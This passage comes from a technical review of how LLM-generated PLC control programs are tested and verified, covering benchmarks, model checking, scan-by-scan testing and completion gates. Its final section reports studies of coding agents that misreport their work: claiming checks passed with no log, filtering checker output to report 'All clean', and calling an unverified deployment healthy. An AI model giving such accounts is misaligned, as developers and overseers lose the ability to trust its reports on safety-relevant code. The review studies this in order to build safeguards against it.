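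Liu and colleagues also created a benchmark in which each task has a requirement in ordinary language, human-checked formal properties, and a reference program. The first public release had 23 tasks. The benchmark associated with the 2026 journal version, in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, has 117.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison on the larger set. The researchers, who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, ran Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and LLM4PLC with seven current models after an audit that revised 53 of the tasks. They checked the finished programs with PLCverif and nuXmv against properties the systems had not seen. A program passed if the tools proved at least 80% of its properties. The last column shows results for an agent with no PLC tools or written PLC guidance.

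| Model | LLM4PLC | AutoPLC | Agents4PLC | Agent without PLC tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.2% | 49.6% | 53.8% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 15.4% | 65.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.7% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.0% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.8% | 59.0% | 74.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 79.5% | 78.6% | 71.8% |
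| Mean | 30.2% | 62.4% | 63.9% | 55.3% |

Surprisingly, AutoPLC scored within 1.5 points of Agents4PLC on a test based on model checking, even though it relies on retrieval and compiler feedback and never runs a model checker. Agents4PLC's lead comes entirely from its results with GLM-5.2. Across the other six models, AutoPLC averages about a point higher. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs, so the two systems are best treated as equal.

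One possible reason is that Agents4PLC did not have access to the properties used for scoring. During generation it presumably had to verify its code against properties derived from the requirement, and a model that misunderstood the requirement would have written the wrong properties. Agents4PLC also took an average of 454 seconds per task, much of it spent running PLCverif and nuXmv.

### Passing with four properties out of five

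The 80% threshold comes from Agents4PLC. Tu and colleagues state it as a formula, where V is the number of properties proved divided by the total number for the task:

pass if V ≥ 0.80

A program with up to four properties has to satisfy all of them. With five to nine, it can violate one and still pass, and with ten to fourteen, it can violate two. The revised benchmark has 607 properties for 117 tasks, about 5.2 per task, so a typical program can pass with one violation.

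The rule gives every property the same weight. The table applies five reasonable properties to the two versions of the tank program.

| Property | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| The fill valve is closed whenever the tank is full | holds | holds |
| The drain valve is closed whenever the tank is empty | holds | holds |
| With the drain valve closed, the fill button opens the fill valve unless the tank is full | holds | holds |
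| With the fill valve closed and its button released, the drain button opens the drain valve unless the tank is empty | holds | holds |
| The two valves are never open together | **violated** | holds |
| Share satisfied | 80% | 100% |
| Result | pass | pass |

The faulty version passes even though it violates the property the interlock was meant to guarantee. With GPT-5.5, 92 of Agents4PLC's 117 programs passed (78.6%), but this figure does not show how many of the 92 satisfied every property.

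The rule can also fail a correct program, because Tu and colleagues count a property as unsatisfied if the verifier reaches no verdict. A correct program with five properties scores 60% and fails if the verifier reaches no verdict on two of them.

A reasonable argument for some tolerance is that benchmark properties can be wrong, as the audit showed, and a strict rule would then penalize models for the benchmark's errors. This matters less once engineers have corrected the tasks, and it never justified treating a violated interlock like any other failure. The verifier already gives a separate result for each property, so researchers could easily report violations separately from missing verdicts and require every safety property to hold.

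### Who writes the properties

Because a proof covers only the stated property, a formula that misstates the requirement can give false confidence.

Translating requirements into temporal logic is difficult for language models. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems, with no examples in the prompt. Only 49 of the formulas (44%) had the right meaning. In one case, the model treated "unless" as a simple negation, but the word meant "until a condition occurs".

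The same mistake would matter in a plant. Take the requirement "the valve stays closed unless the operator confirms". Read as a negation, it becomes:

G (¬Confirm → ¬Valve)

This formula forces the valve to close as soon as the operator releases the confirmation button. The intended meaning is probably that the valve stays closed until the first confirmation:

(¬Valve U Confirm) ∨ G ¬Valve

The second half covers the case in which the operator never confirms. A model checker would accept either formula, because both are valid LTL.

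GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write better formulas, but faulty code can still mislead them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models, including GPT-5.5, generated for incorrect C programs. In most of the cases that the verifier could decide, it correctly rejected the program. In a smaller number it accepted the program, more often because the model had written the code's error into the specification than because the specification was too weak. This happened even with structurally simple programs. Stronger models wrote more valid specifications, but also more complex ones that the researchers could not fully check.

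The risk is greater when one model writes both the program and its properties, because it can misread the requirement in the same way twice. In the tank example, a model might take the requirement to mean that draining must not start while someone is pressing the fill button. It would then write:

G (¬Drain → X (FillButton → ¬Drain))

The faulty program satisfies this formula in every reachable state, so the model checker would return a proof and the repair loop would end, even though both valves could still open together.

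No automatic method reliably detects this kind of error. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) found that existing methods focus on whether a formula is well formed and offer little help in checking whether it captures the original intent. A second model might help if it wrote the properties from the requirement without seeing the code, although an ambiguous sentence could mislead both models. It is safest for an engineer who knows the machine to write the critical properties, or at least to read them. The templates in ESBMC-PLC make this easier because "these two outputs are mutually exclusive" is much harder to misread than a nested formula.

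### State growth, timers and real numbers

Even a correctly specified property can't be verified if the search of the program's states never finishes. Each additional Boolean variable doubles the number of possible states. A 16-bit timer value multiplies it by 65,536, and eight such timers have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations of values.

How badly this affects a tool depends on its method. Dantas and colleagues compared ESBMC-PLC+ with nuXmv's decision diagrams on safe and unsafe versions of four ladder programs, some of which had up to eight integer timer variables. ESBMC-PLC+, whose solver covers all the values of a timer in a single query, was 400 to 2,000 times faster on the programs with integer timers and completed proofs that nuXmv could not finish in 120 seconds. The comparison is small, and Dantas and colleagues built the faster tool, but it suggests that many failures to reach a verdict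 come from the verifier rather than the program.

Timers also cause problems before the search begins, because the translator has to reproduce their exact behavior. Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, in *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, describe two kinds of on-delay timer found in industrial code. The standard kind restarts if its input goes false, even briefly, while the kind in some vendor libraries and older systems keeps the time already accumulated. With a preset of five scans and an input that is false only in scan 3, the standard timer fires at the end of scan 8 and the accumulating one at the end of scan 6, so a proof based on the wrong kind would not apply to the machine.

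ESBMC-PLC+ models the standard timers, but the PLCverif and nuXmv setup that Tu and colleagues used reached no verdict on any program with an on-delay timer. When a ladder diagram contains a vendor's own function block, ESBMC-PLC+ issues a warning and lets the block's output take any value. A safety proof therefore holds however the block behaves, but the tool can report counterexamples that could not occur with the real block.

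Real numbers are hard to verify because computers round them. A REAL variable in a PLC has 32 bits and about seven digits of precision. If a flow meter's total is stored as a REAL and increases by 1 litre per pulse, it stops at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number and rounding returns the old value. A checker that treated REAL as an exact number could prove that a batch will end at 20 million litres, even though the controller's total would never reach that value. Modelling the rounding avoids this error but makes the formula much harder to solve. ESBMC-PLC+ supports REAL in ST but not in ladder diagrams.

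In practice, real numbers may be less of an obstacle to verification than timers. Tu and colleagues obtained a definite verdict on 87.0% of the properties for programs with REAL variables, compared with 75.7% for programs with neither REAL variables nor timers.

### Deductive verification

Deductive verification uses logical proof instead of searching through states. The engineer gives each function a contract of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The verifier turns the code and the contract into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them for all permitted inputs.

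For the tank, a contract on one scan could use "at most one valve is open" as both its precondition and its postcondition. The repaired program meets this contract and both valves start closed, so the property holds after every scan. The verifier doesn't have to list the states that the program can reach. The main drawback is the effort of writing the contracts, which becomes harder when the program keeps more state between scans.

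Salari and colleagues applied this method to 13 POUs from a train's electropneumatic brake control system. Their translator, PyLC+, converts function block diagrams into Python, and the Nagini verifier checks the Python against contracts. A language model drafted the contracts and the surrounding code. The researchers then rewrote both by hand, using Nagini's counterexamples to find mistakes such as a missing rule that a latch's reset input takes priority over its set input.

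Nagini verified all 13 POUs, in 21.5 to 32.2 seconds each. Size made little difference: a stateless POU with 50 blocks was the fastest to verify, and one with 29 blocks, five of which kept state, was the slowest. But the researchers left out POUs with features that Nagini could not easily handle, such as precise floating-point behaviour and vendor blocks with hidden state.

The proofs cover the full block diagrams of six POUs. For another six, they use simplified versions of details such as timers or division. For the last POU, which controls the hold brake, they cover only an abstract Python function based on its requirements.

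The simplified timer has no clock and records only whether it has expired. The printed code marks it as expired in the first scan in which the input is true, so a three-second delay behaves the same as no delay in the model. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model exact timing and leave it to future work.

One of their printed examples, the isolation logic for a magnetic brake, shows how a proof can succeed without checking the program's logic. The specification is a function that computes the expected output, and the postcondition requires the checked function to return the same value. But the checked function only calls the specification and returns its result, so the verifier compares the specification with itself. The proof would still succeed if an engineer reversed the brake logic in the translated program.

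For another POU, the researchers describe a better contract, which compares the translated program's output with the specification. To show that Nagini can detect errors, they reversed the postcondition, and Nagini returned a counterexample. Putting a fault in the program and leaving the contract unchanged would be a more informative test. If the proof still succeeds, the contract does not cover that fault.

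## Testing generated programs scan by scan

Testing against a reference program doesn't require formal properties to be specified, because the reference supplies the expected value of every output. The two programs have to run under identical conditions for the comparison to be fair.

Software on an ordinary computer stands in for the controller. It starts both programs from the same initial values. For each scan, it gives both the same inputs, moves a simulated clock forward by one scan interval, runs each program once and records the outputs. The simulated clock gives the timers in both programs the same time. With the computer's own clock, a 5-second timer could expire a scan later in one program than in the other, and the test would report a fault that did not exist.

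The generated program passes if

generated(s, t) = reference(s, t) for every scenario s and every scan t

where each side stands for the values of all the outputs. A scenario is one sequence of inputs from a fresh start. The two programs can use different internal variables and different algorithms, as long as their outputs agree.

### CycleBench

Chen and colleagues measured compilation rates in a trial that mainly tested generated programs scan by scan. Their benchmark, CycleBench (October 2026), has 301 tasks, with 684 scenarios and 61,424 scans in total.

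The reference programs are existing ST code from GitHub, from the AutoPLC and Agents4PLC collections, and from the examples that come with two open-source PLC tools. Chen and colleagues started with 591 candidates. They removed 12 that did not run properly in the test software and another 274 as near-duplicates or during manual selection. For the remaining 305, they adapted existing requirements or had language models help draft new ones from the code. Models also proposed input sequences, but the expected outputs come only from running the reference programs. Two PLC engineers then reviewed each requirement alongside its program and scenarios. They corrected some prompts and some reference code, and removed four tasks.

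A model attempting a task receives the requirement, the names and types of the inputs and outputs, their initial values, and any constants such as delays. It does not receive the reference or the scenarios.

The median task has two inputs, two outputs, a 29-line reference and a single scenario of 15 scans, while one task accounts for 17,606 scans. Only 32 tasks use timers. Because many tasks have only one short scenario, a program can pass and still fail on a combination of inputs that the scenario leaves out. The inputs also come from a fixed list, so a wrong output never changes the next sensor readings, whereas it does in the simulated plants of *PLCWorld*.

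### How many programs compile and then fail

Chen and colleagues prompted eight models both directly and through adapted versions of Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed the test, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed it.

| Method, average of eight models | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 84.9% | 74.6% |
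| LLM4PLC, adapted | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| Agents4PLC, adapted | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| AutoPLC, adapted | 72.3% | 62.9% |

LLM4PLC's compiler feedback raised the compilation rate by nearly six points but did not increase the number of correct programs. With GPT-5.5, the adapted LLM4PLC's programs compiled on 99.3% of tasks but passed the tests on only 84.1%, compared with 84.4% for a direct prompt. Agents4PLC's lead over the direct prompt is small enough to be due to chance.

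These figures do not show how well the original systems work. Chen and colleagues left model checking out of the adapted LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, although it was the main idea of both, because they had no validated set of properties that matched their tasks. A model checker might have caught some of the programs that compiled and failed. The researchers also reran SemaPLC, but only with GPT-4o and under a budget that rules out a direct comparison.

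The pass rate falls steeply as programs get longer. The table gives the direct-prompt results for all eight models.

| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compiled | Passed | Compiled programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.8% | 87.2% | 4% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.6% | 80.4% | 9% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.9% | 54.6% | 25% |
| More than 80 | 27 | 72.7% | 48.6% | 33% |

Programs in the two longest groups compile equally often, but those in the longest group are more likely to be wrong. A third of them fail after compiling. Even 80 lines is short for an industrial program, and nearly three-quarters of the tasks have reference programs of 40 lines or fewer, so the overall average of 74.6% is weak evidence of performance on a program for a whole machine.

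### Two faults, traced through the scans

GPT-4o's faulty shift register has all the correct assignments, but in the wrong order. The table shows both programs, statement by statement, during the scan in which a new bit, D0 = 0, enters a register holding 1111. The bits are listed from Q0 to Q3.

| Step | Reference | Register | GPT-4o | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1111 | – | 1111 |
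| 1 | Q3 := Q2 | 1111 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 |
| 2 | Q2 := Q1 | 1111 | Q1 := Q0 | 0011 |
| 3 | Q1 := Q0 | 1111 | Q2 := Q1 | 0001 |
| 4 | Q0 := D0 | **0111** | Q3 := Q2 | **0000** |

GPT-4o's second statement should copy the old value of Q0, but the first statement has already overwritten it, so the 0 travels through the whole register in one scan.

Another program in the trial controls a light with a motion sensor. It uses an off-delay timer, which switches on with its input and stays on for a preset time after the input goes false. In simplified form, the faulty code does this:

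```
OffDelay(PT := T#5s);
OffDelay.IN := Motion;
Light := OffDelay.Q;
```

The first line runs the timer, and the second gives it the current sensor reading, so the timer always uses the reading from the previous scan.

| Scan | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light, reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light, generated program | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

At scan 7 someone walks in, but the timer still has the 0 from scan 6 and the light stays off. At scan 8 the timer receives the 1 from scan 7, and the two programs' outputs match again. Passing the input in the call, as OffDelay(IN := Motion, PT := T#5s), removes the one-scan delay.

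Nobody would notice a light that comes on one scan late. The same delay could matter more if another part of the program acts on the output in the same scan, for example to count parts or release an interlock. A comparison with a reference cannot distinguish these cases, so it counts both as failures.

Chen and colleagues studied programs that five of the models wrote from a direct prompt. They examined all 157 that compiled and ran to the end but gave at least one wrong output. A reviewer assigned each program a main cause for its errors.

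| Main cause | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updating outputs | 43 | 27.4% |
| Arithmetic or boundary logic | 35 | 22.3% |
| Timing or call order | 25 | 15.9% |
| Reset or priority | 15 | 9.6% |
| Keeping or overwriting state | 14 | 8.9% |
| Detecting an edge | 13 | 8.3% |
| Initial values | 9 | 5.7% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 1.9% |

The categories overlap, since a program may update an output wrongly because it mishandled an edge or a stored value. A second person independently labelled 40 of the programs and agreed on 33. Six of the seven disagreements were over whether to use the broad first category or a more specific one. Only the three numerical precision cases might be harmless rounding differences.

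### How often to compare the outputs

A tester could save effort by comparing outputs at only some scans. Chen and colleagues measured how much this would weaken the test by taking the complete recordings of the 157 failures and ignoring part of each recording. They kept the first and last scans of each scenario in every row of the table except the last.

| Scans compared | Failures missed | Apparent pass rate |
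|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.5% |
| Every second scan | 11 | 80.3% |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 81.8% |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 82.7% |
| Last scan only | 98 | 86.0% |

The programs are the same in every row. Checking only the last scan misses 62% of the failures because wrong outputs often become correct before the scenario ends. In 144 of the 157 programs, the outputs disagreed with the reference and later agreed again within the same scenario. In 115, no disagreement lasted more than five consecutive scans.

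Detection also depends on which scan the tester starts from. If the tester compares every s-th scan and a single disagreement lasts L scans, the number of starting points that reveal it, out of s possible ones, is the smaller of L and s. With s = 5, one starting point in five catches the late light, which is wrong for one scan, and two in five catch the shift register, which is wrong for two. Across the 157 failures, checking every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44, depending on the starting point.

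Comparing every scan adds very little work once the programs are running, so there is seldom a good reason to skip any in a software test. Archives of real plant data, however, typically store one sample a second, so they capture only every tenth scan of a controller with a 100-millisecond scan time.

### CycleGen

An engineer who asks a model for a new program has no reference to test it against. Chen and colleagues' generator, CycleGen, has the model write its own tests instead.

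The model first writes up to six test cases from the requirement. Each case lists the inputs for up to ten scans, the expected outputs after each scan, and the part of the requirement it is meant to test. A conventional program rejects the whole set if, for example, the same history of inputs has two different expected outputs.

The same model then writes five complete programs in a separate context, without seeing the tests. Each program that fails to compile gets one repair. CycleGen runs the same tests on every program that compiles and ranks the programs by whether they ran to the end, then by how many cases they passed, and then by how few individual outputs were wrong. The earliest program wins a tie. The winner does not have to pass all the tests, because CycleGen uses them only to choose between programs.

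Good evidence supports writing the tests before the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models Python tasks for which a model had already produced a subtly wrong program. Tests that the model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone detected 25%, which still left most of the faults undetected. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained it. A model that can see the code seems to derive its expected outputs from what the code does.

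For writing tests, a fresh context may matter more than a different model. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small web services. A model that had not seen the code being built wrote tests that found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and using a model from another company brought no further improvement. However, the builder's original programs were correct, so the experiment measured gaps in the tests and provides little evidence about what happens when the builder misunderstands the requirement.

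CycleGen can miss a misread requirement, as can model checking when one model writes both the program and its properties. For example, a requirement might say "the light stays on for 30 seconds after motion". If the model counts from when motion starts, its tests will expect the light to go off 30 seconds later, even if someone is still moving. All five programs may do the same, even though the model wrote them in a separate context.

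### What each part of CycleGen adds

Chen and colleagues tested CycleGen with parts removed, reusing the same five programs and the same tests for each task. The table shows results averaged over the eight models. Token counts are totals per task, where a token is a word fragment that a model reads or writes.

| Version | Compiled | Passed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, direct prompt | 84.9% | 74.63% | 1,929 |
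| Five programs, first that compiles | 92.2% | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| Five programs and self-tests | 92.2% | 81.02% | 16,015 |
| Five programs and compiler repair | 94.9% | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| CycleGen, with both | 94.9% | 83.31% | 18,197 |

More than half of the improvement comes from writing five programs and taking the first that compiles. Compiler repair then adds 1.75 points. Self-tests replace a wrong program with a correct one in 49 cases and do the reverse in ten, which adds another 1.62 points. When the steps are added in this order, each additional correct program takes about 147,000 tokens with extra candidates, 125,000 with repair and 387,000 with self-tests.

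CycleGen uses more than nine times as many tokens as a direct prompt, and stronger models gain least from it. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 84.4% to 86.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose from 58.5% to 73.8%. GPT-5.5 with a direct prompt did better than five of the other seven models did with CycleGen. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not in the trial and might gain even less. Chen and colleagues developed CycleGen on CycleBench, so its advantage could shrink on new tasks.

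Writing more than five programs did not help. With eight, CycleGen used 38.8% more tokens and passed four fewer of the 2,408 task-model combinations. The larger sets contained a correct program slightly more often, but the self-tests did not identify it.

With five programs, CycleGen failed in 402 cases. In 327 of them, none of the five matched the reference, so no selection method could have helped. The other 75 cases had a correct program, but in six of them it had the wrong interface and could not have been used. Ties accounted for 15 of the remaining 69 cases. In 13 of the ties, the right and wrong programs gave identical outputs in every self-test, so even perfect expected values would not have separated them without different test inputs.

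### When the test is wrong

Chen and colleagues also ran the models' tests on the reference programs. For a sample of 24 tasks, the eight models should have produced 192 test suites. Forty-eight were missing or broke the format rules, and six did not run to the end on the reference program.

In the remaining 138 suites, the expected outputs were right for 83.9% of the scans. But each suite contains many expected outputs, and one mistake is enough to fail a correct program, so the reference passed every case in only 75 of the 138 suites.

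CycleGen can tolerate this because a wrong expected value often counts equally against all five candidates. The same tests would do more damage if code had to pass them to be accepted, since nearly half of the suites would reject a correct program. In a repair loop, they would lead the model to change code that already worked. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found this problem on two sets of short Python tasks, where model-written tests rejected more correct programs than wrong ones.

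Newer models have the same difficulty with larger software. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked four models to write tests from specifications of changes to real Python projects, then ran the tests on the developers' correct code. The correct code passed 56% of the suites by Claude Fable 5, 42% of those by GLM-5.2, 36% by Kimi K3 and 30% by GPT-5.6. However, Fable 5's suites caught only 13% of the wrong programs, while GLM-5.2's caught 84%. The figures for wrong programs are rough because they come from at most 20 projects, but they suggest that some suites reject little correct code because they test very little.

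Writing tests for PLC programs also requires working out the expected outputs over many scans. In *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2024), an early study at ABB, Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of ten ST function blocks and had it write tests for them. For a checksum generator and a sine-wave generator, the tests ran every statement, but every expected output was wrong. GPT-4 could identify which branches the inputs had to reach, but it could not do the arithmetic reliably.

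A failed test can also reveal a real fault in the program. One of the ABB blocks converts whole numbers into hexadecimal text. Eight of its 18 tests failed, all with negative inputs, and the block did mishandle negative numbers. But GPT-4 had included −32768 twice, with an expected output of 8000 in one test and FFFF8000 in the other, so at least one of those expected outputs was wrong. Someone who knows what the block is supposed to do still has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault.

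### Planting faults to measure the tests

A test suite must reject faulty programs as well as accept correct ones. Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults by running it on copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault. The suite detects, or "kills", a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

The conveyor program stops the motor with this condition:

```
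IF Stop OR NOT GuardClosed THEN
```

A mutant might replace OR with AND, so that the motor stops only if someone presses Stop while the door is open. A test that opens the door without pressing Stop kills this mutant, but one that does both in the same scan does not, even though it runs every statement in the program.

In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) made the first public set of mutants for ST, with 108 usable mutants of 11 programs. The mutants cover seven kinds of change, such as replacing a constant, turning < into ≤, or adding or removing a NOT. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write tests for the original programs, then ran the tests on the mutants.

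GPT-5.2's and Claude's tests each killed 93 of the 108 mutants (86.1%). Kabir and colleagues report 102 for Gemini and conclude that it did significantly better. But their results for the individual programs add up to 92, which would make the three models practically equal.

Even 86% is probably too high. The researchers counted a mutant as killed if its outputs differed from those the model had predicted. When a prediction was wrong, the mutant counted as killed even though the correct program would have failed too. In a smaller experiment with 50 mutants, Chen and colleagues counted a detection only if the same suite had accepted the reference program. Suites that had accepted it rejected the mutant in 73% of pairs. But so many suites were invalid, rejected the reference program or missed the faults that only 43 of the original 192 detected any mutant.

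The weakest results in STMutants are for SEQUENCE_8, a 211-line block that switches up to eight signals in sequence. GPT-5.2's tests killed five of its ten mutants, and Gemini's and Claude's killed one each. Most of the planted faults are in nested conditions that control the steps of the sequence, so several scans pass before an output changes. To catch a fault, a test has to take the block through the right steps and predict the outputs along the way. In the ABB study, GPT-4 had written only two tests for the same block, and they ran 59% of its statements. A model's own tests are least reliable for sequences with timers, which are common in real machines.

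### Programs rebuilt from recordings

In an older plant, the trusted program may exist only inside the controller, because the source code is lost or locked in a proprietary tool. The plant's data archive still holds a recording, or trace, of the inputs and outputs. Chang and Khan (2026) tested in *Trace2ST* whether a language model can rebuild a program from such a trace. Their results also show how strongly a match with the trace supports the conclusion that the rebuilt program is correct.

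One experiment used 47 public Structured Text (ST) programs, each recorded for 4,000 scans with random inputs. Software condensed each recording into a summary of value ranges, output changes and possible rules, such as a constant delay between an input and an output. A fresh Claude agent then wrote a program from the summary without seeing the original. To check it, the software replayed the recorded inputs through the new program and returned up to four excerpts where the outputs differed from the recording. Each agent got at most three of these checks.

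Forty-three of the 47 programs reproduced their recordings exactly. Chang and Khan then tested 45 of the programs on new random input sequences. Their outputs agreed with the original's in 94% of scans on average, and 25 programs agreed in every scan. On sequences designed to reach rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter at its limit, agreement fell to 83%, and only 12 of the 47 programs agreed in every scan. One pulse generator had matched its recording in all 4,000 scans but matched the original in only 13% of scans on these sequences.

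The recordings did not contain the missing behaviour. In an earlier trial with a simulated controller, for instance, the agent chose a delay of 1 second where the original had 1.5. If an input never stays on long enough for a timer to fire, any delay longer than the longest pulse fits the trace. An output that never changes during the recording is also easy to match. In 21 of the 47 programs, the random inputs left at least one output inactive.

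Chang and Khan took 31 programs that had not been perfect and gave new agents the original recording along with one of the specially designed sequences. Average agreement rose from 80% to 98% on a further sequence that none of the agents had seen. This suggests that well-chosen inputs are more useful for testing in general than long recordings of normal operation.

Chang and Khan also built state machines from the recordings with an older, standard algorithm that uses no language model. Judged by the recordings alone, these looked as good as the agents' programs, agreeing in 97% of scans, but with new random inputs they agreed in only 40%. They had largely memorised the sequence of events. The algorithm does not model elapsed time, so at 100 milliseconds a scan it represents a 3-second timer as 30 separate states.

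The software that runs the comparison can be wrong too. Chang and Khan wrote their own ST interpreter and checked it against two independent open-source tools, which exposed several errors in the interpreter. Its results then matched Matiec's in every scan of 135 of 144 comparisons. The other nine differed because Matiec converts a time value into a number of seconds and the interpreter used milliseconds, a choice the standard leaves to the vendor. A program that converts a 5-second delay into a number would get 5 on a controller that uses seconds and 5,000 on one that uses milliseconds. CycleBench runs both the reference and the generated program through Matiec, so it could not reveal that a program depends on this choice.

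Reference programs also have faults. Thirty of the 47 programs came with rules from their authors, 275 in all, such as a condition that must hold whenever an alarm is active. Under the specially designed inputs, the reference programs broke two of these rules. One program let an operator lower a capacity limit below the number of items already counted, and another accepted a "high-high" alarm limit below the "high" one. A generated program that handled either case correctly would have failed a comparison with the reference program.

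## Tying acceptance to checks on the delivered version

Compilers, model checkers and test runs produce evidence about a program, but in many agent systems the model still decides when its work is finished. A completion gate is a rule in the surrounding software that makes this decision instead, accepting code only when the required checks have passed on the current version.

### Passes without a log and passes for an older version

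An agent can report that a check passed when no log supports it, either because it never ran the check or because the output did not show what the agent claims. It can also run a check properly and then edit the program, so the pass applies to an earlier version.

Suppose an agent tests the conveyor program from the first section in its original order, which keeps the motor off while the guard door is open. The agent then moves the start block to the end to tidy the layout. The log correctly records a pass for the original order, but in the delivered program the start button runs the motor with the door open.

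Both problems occur in general software work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. Another agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version and the new one had not started.

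How often this happens probably depends on the agent and the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents. The analysis could read the tool calls of two of them, and those two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved.

Comparing reports with logs would settle only a minority of agents' wrong or unsupported claims. Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. At most 46 concerned whether an action took place, the result of a check or the version checked. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes after genuine checks. For example, one agent tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung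 in the real program. A completion gate therefore needs checks that cover the right behaviour, as well as accurate records of those checks.

### The acceptance loop in SemaPLC

SemaPLC, which Tu and colleagues first described in August 2026, takes a requirement and either the interface of an isolated POU or an existing PLC project. It then works through these steps:

1. The agent reads the project, finds the modules that the new logic must fit, and looks for variables and function blocks to reuse. For an isolated POU, it reads only the interface.
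2. The model writes a first version.
3. The agent reviews this version against the requirement, clause by clause.
4. A compiler builds the program, together with the rest of the project if there is one.
5. The agent loads a test copy onto a live PLC runtime, forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the requirement demands.
6. The surrounding software compares each reported verdict with the log of tool calls. A verdict without a matching entry counts as unchecked.
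7. If the verdicts meet the completion criteria, the gate accepts the program. Otherwise the model receives the diagnostics and repairs the code, with at most two repairs for each check.
8. Any edit cancels all the verdicts, including the passes, and every check runs again.
9. If no failed check has a repair left, or the overall budget runs out, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete and lists the verdicts it has.

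With three checks and two repairs for each, the loop allows at most six rounds of repair. If the only problem is a missing log entry, the model has nothing to repair, and the published algorithm also ends without accepting the program.

The specification review follows a checklist, which covers, for example, whether the program assigns a value to every output named in the requirement and whether a controller keeps regulating after its sensor has failed. The first check matters because a program that never assigns an output can still compile, leaving that output at its initial value forever. But the agent does this review itself, and it also derives the scenarios for the live run from its own reading of the requirement. If it misreads the requirement, an incorrect program can pass both checks, just as incorrect code can pass tests written by the same model.

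In the live run, the kind of failure suggests where to look for the fault. An output that never changes suggests a missing connection, one that changes to the wrong value suggests faulty block logic, and one that changes late suggests a timer or an edge detector. SemaPLC samples the outputs instead of recording every scan. Its persistent assertions are meant to catch short events, but an error lasting only a scan or two could still go undetected. As in CycleBench, the inputs do not respond to the outputs, and *PLCWorld* lists no plant-level checks for SemaPLC.

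### Matching the verdict to the file

The live run uses a test copy because the agent needs fixed input addresses to force values, and these don't belong in the delivered file. SemaPLC therefore applies three conditions before delivery. The delivered file must contain no such addresses. Its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, must match that of the last version that compiled. The log must show that the agent deployed a program and forced inputs.

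As Tu and colleagues describe them, none of these conditions compares the logic in the test copy with the logic in the delivered file. An agent that fixed a fault only in the test copy could apparently satisfy all three. The hash strongly links the delivered program to its compilation, but the link to the live run depends on the agent having copied the program accurately.

A matching hash also does not show that the requirement or the test has stayed the same. *AgentEval* (2026) describes an experiment with 48 altered records of agent assessments. A check based only on hashes accepted 36 of them, because the files still matched even though something else, such as the specification or the scope of the test, had changed. If an engineer raises a tank's high-level limit after a program has passed, the program's hash stays the same, but the earlier pass is little evidence that the program meets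 the new requirement.

Cancelling every verdict after every edit is simple but expensive, since a corrected comment triggers another full round of checks. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, proposes a more selective rule. For each check, the software records F, the set of functions and variables that the check relied on. A verdict obtained on version a still holds for version b if

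text of u in b = text of u in a, for every u in F

In a trial on invented revision histories of small Python programs, this rule used 34% fewer test runs than rechecking everything and gave the same verdict in all 6,420 comparisons. A policy that stopped checking after the first success missed every fault that came back later.

SemaPLC's rule amounts to putting the whole program in F, which is probably the better choice for control code. Alenezi's guarantee requires checks that always give the same result on the same code, and a more cautious fallback wherever a check depends on time or external inputs and outputs. Most control programs depend on inputs and outputs, and many also depend on timers.

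### Two conditions for one setpoint

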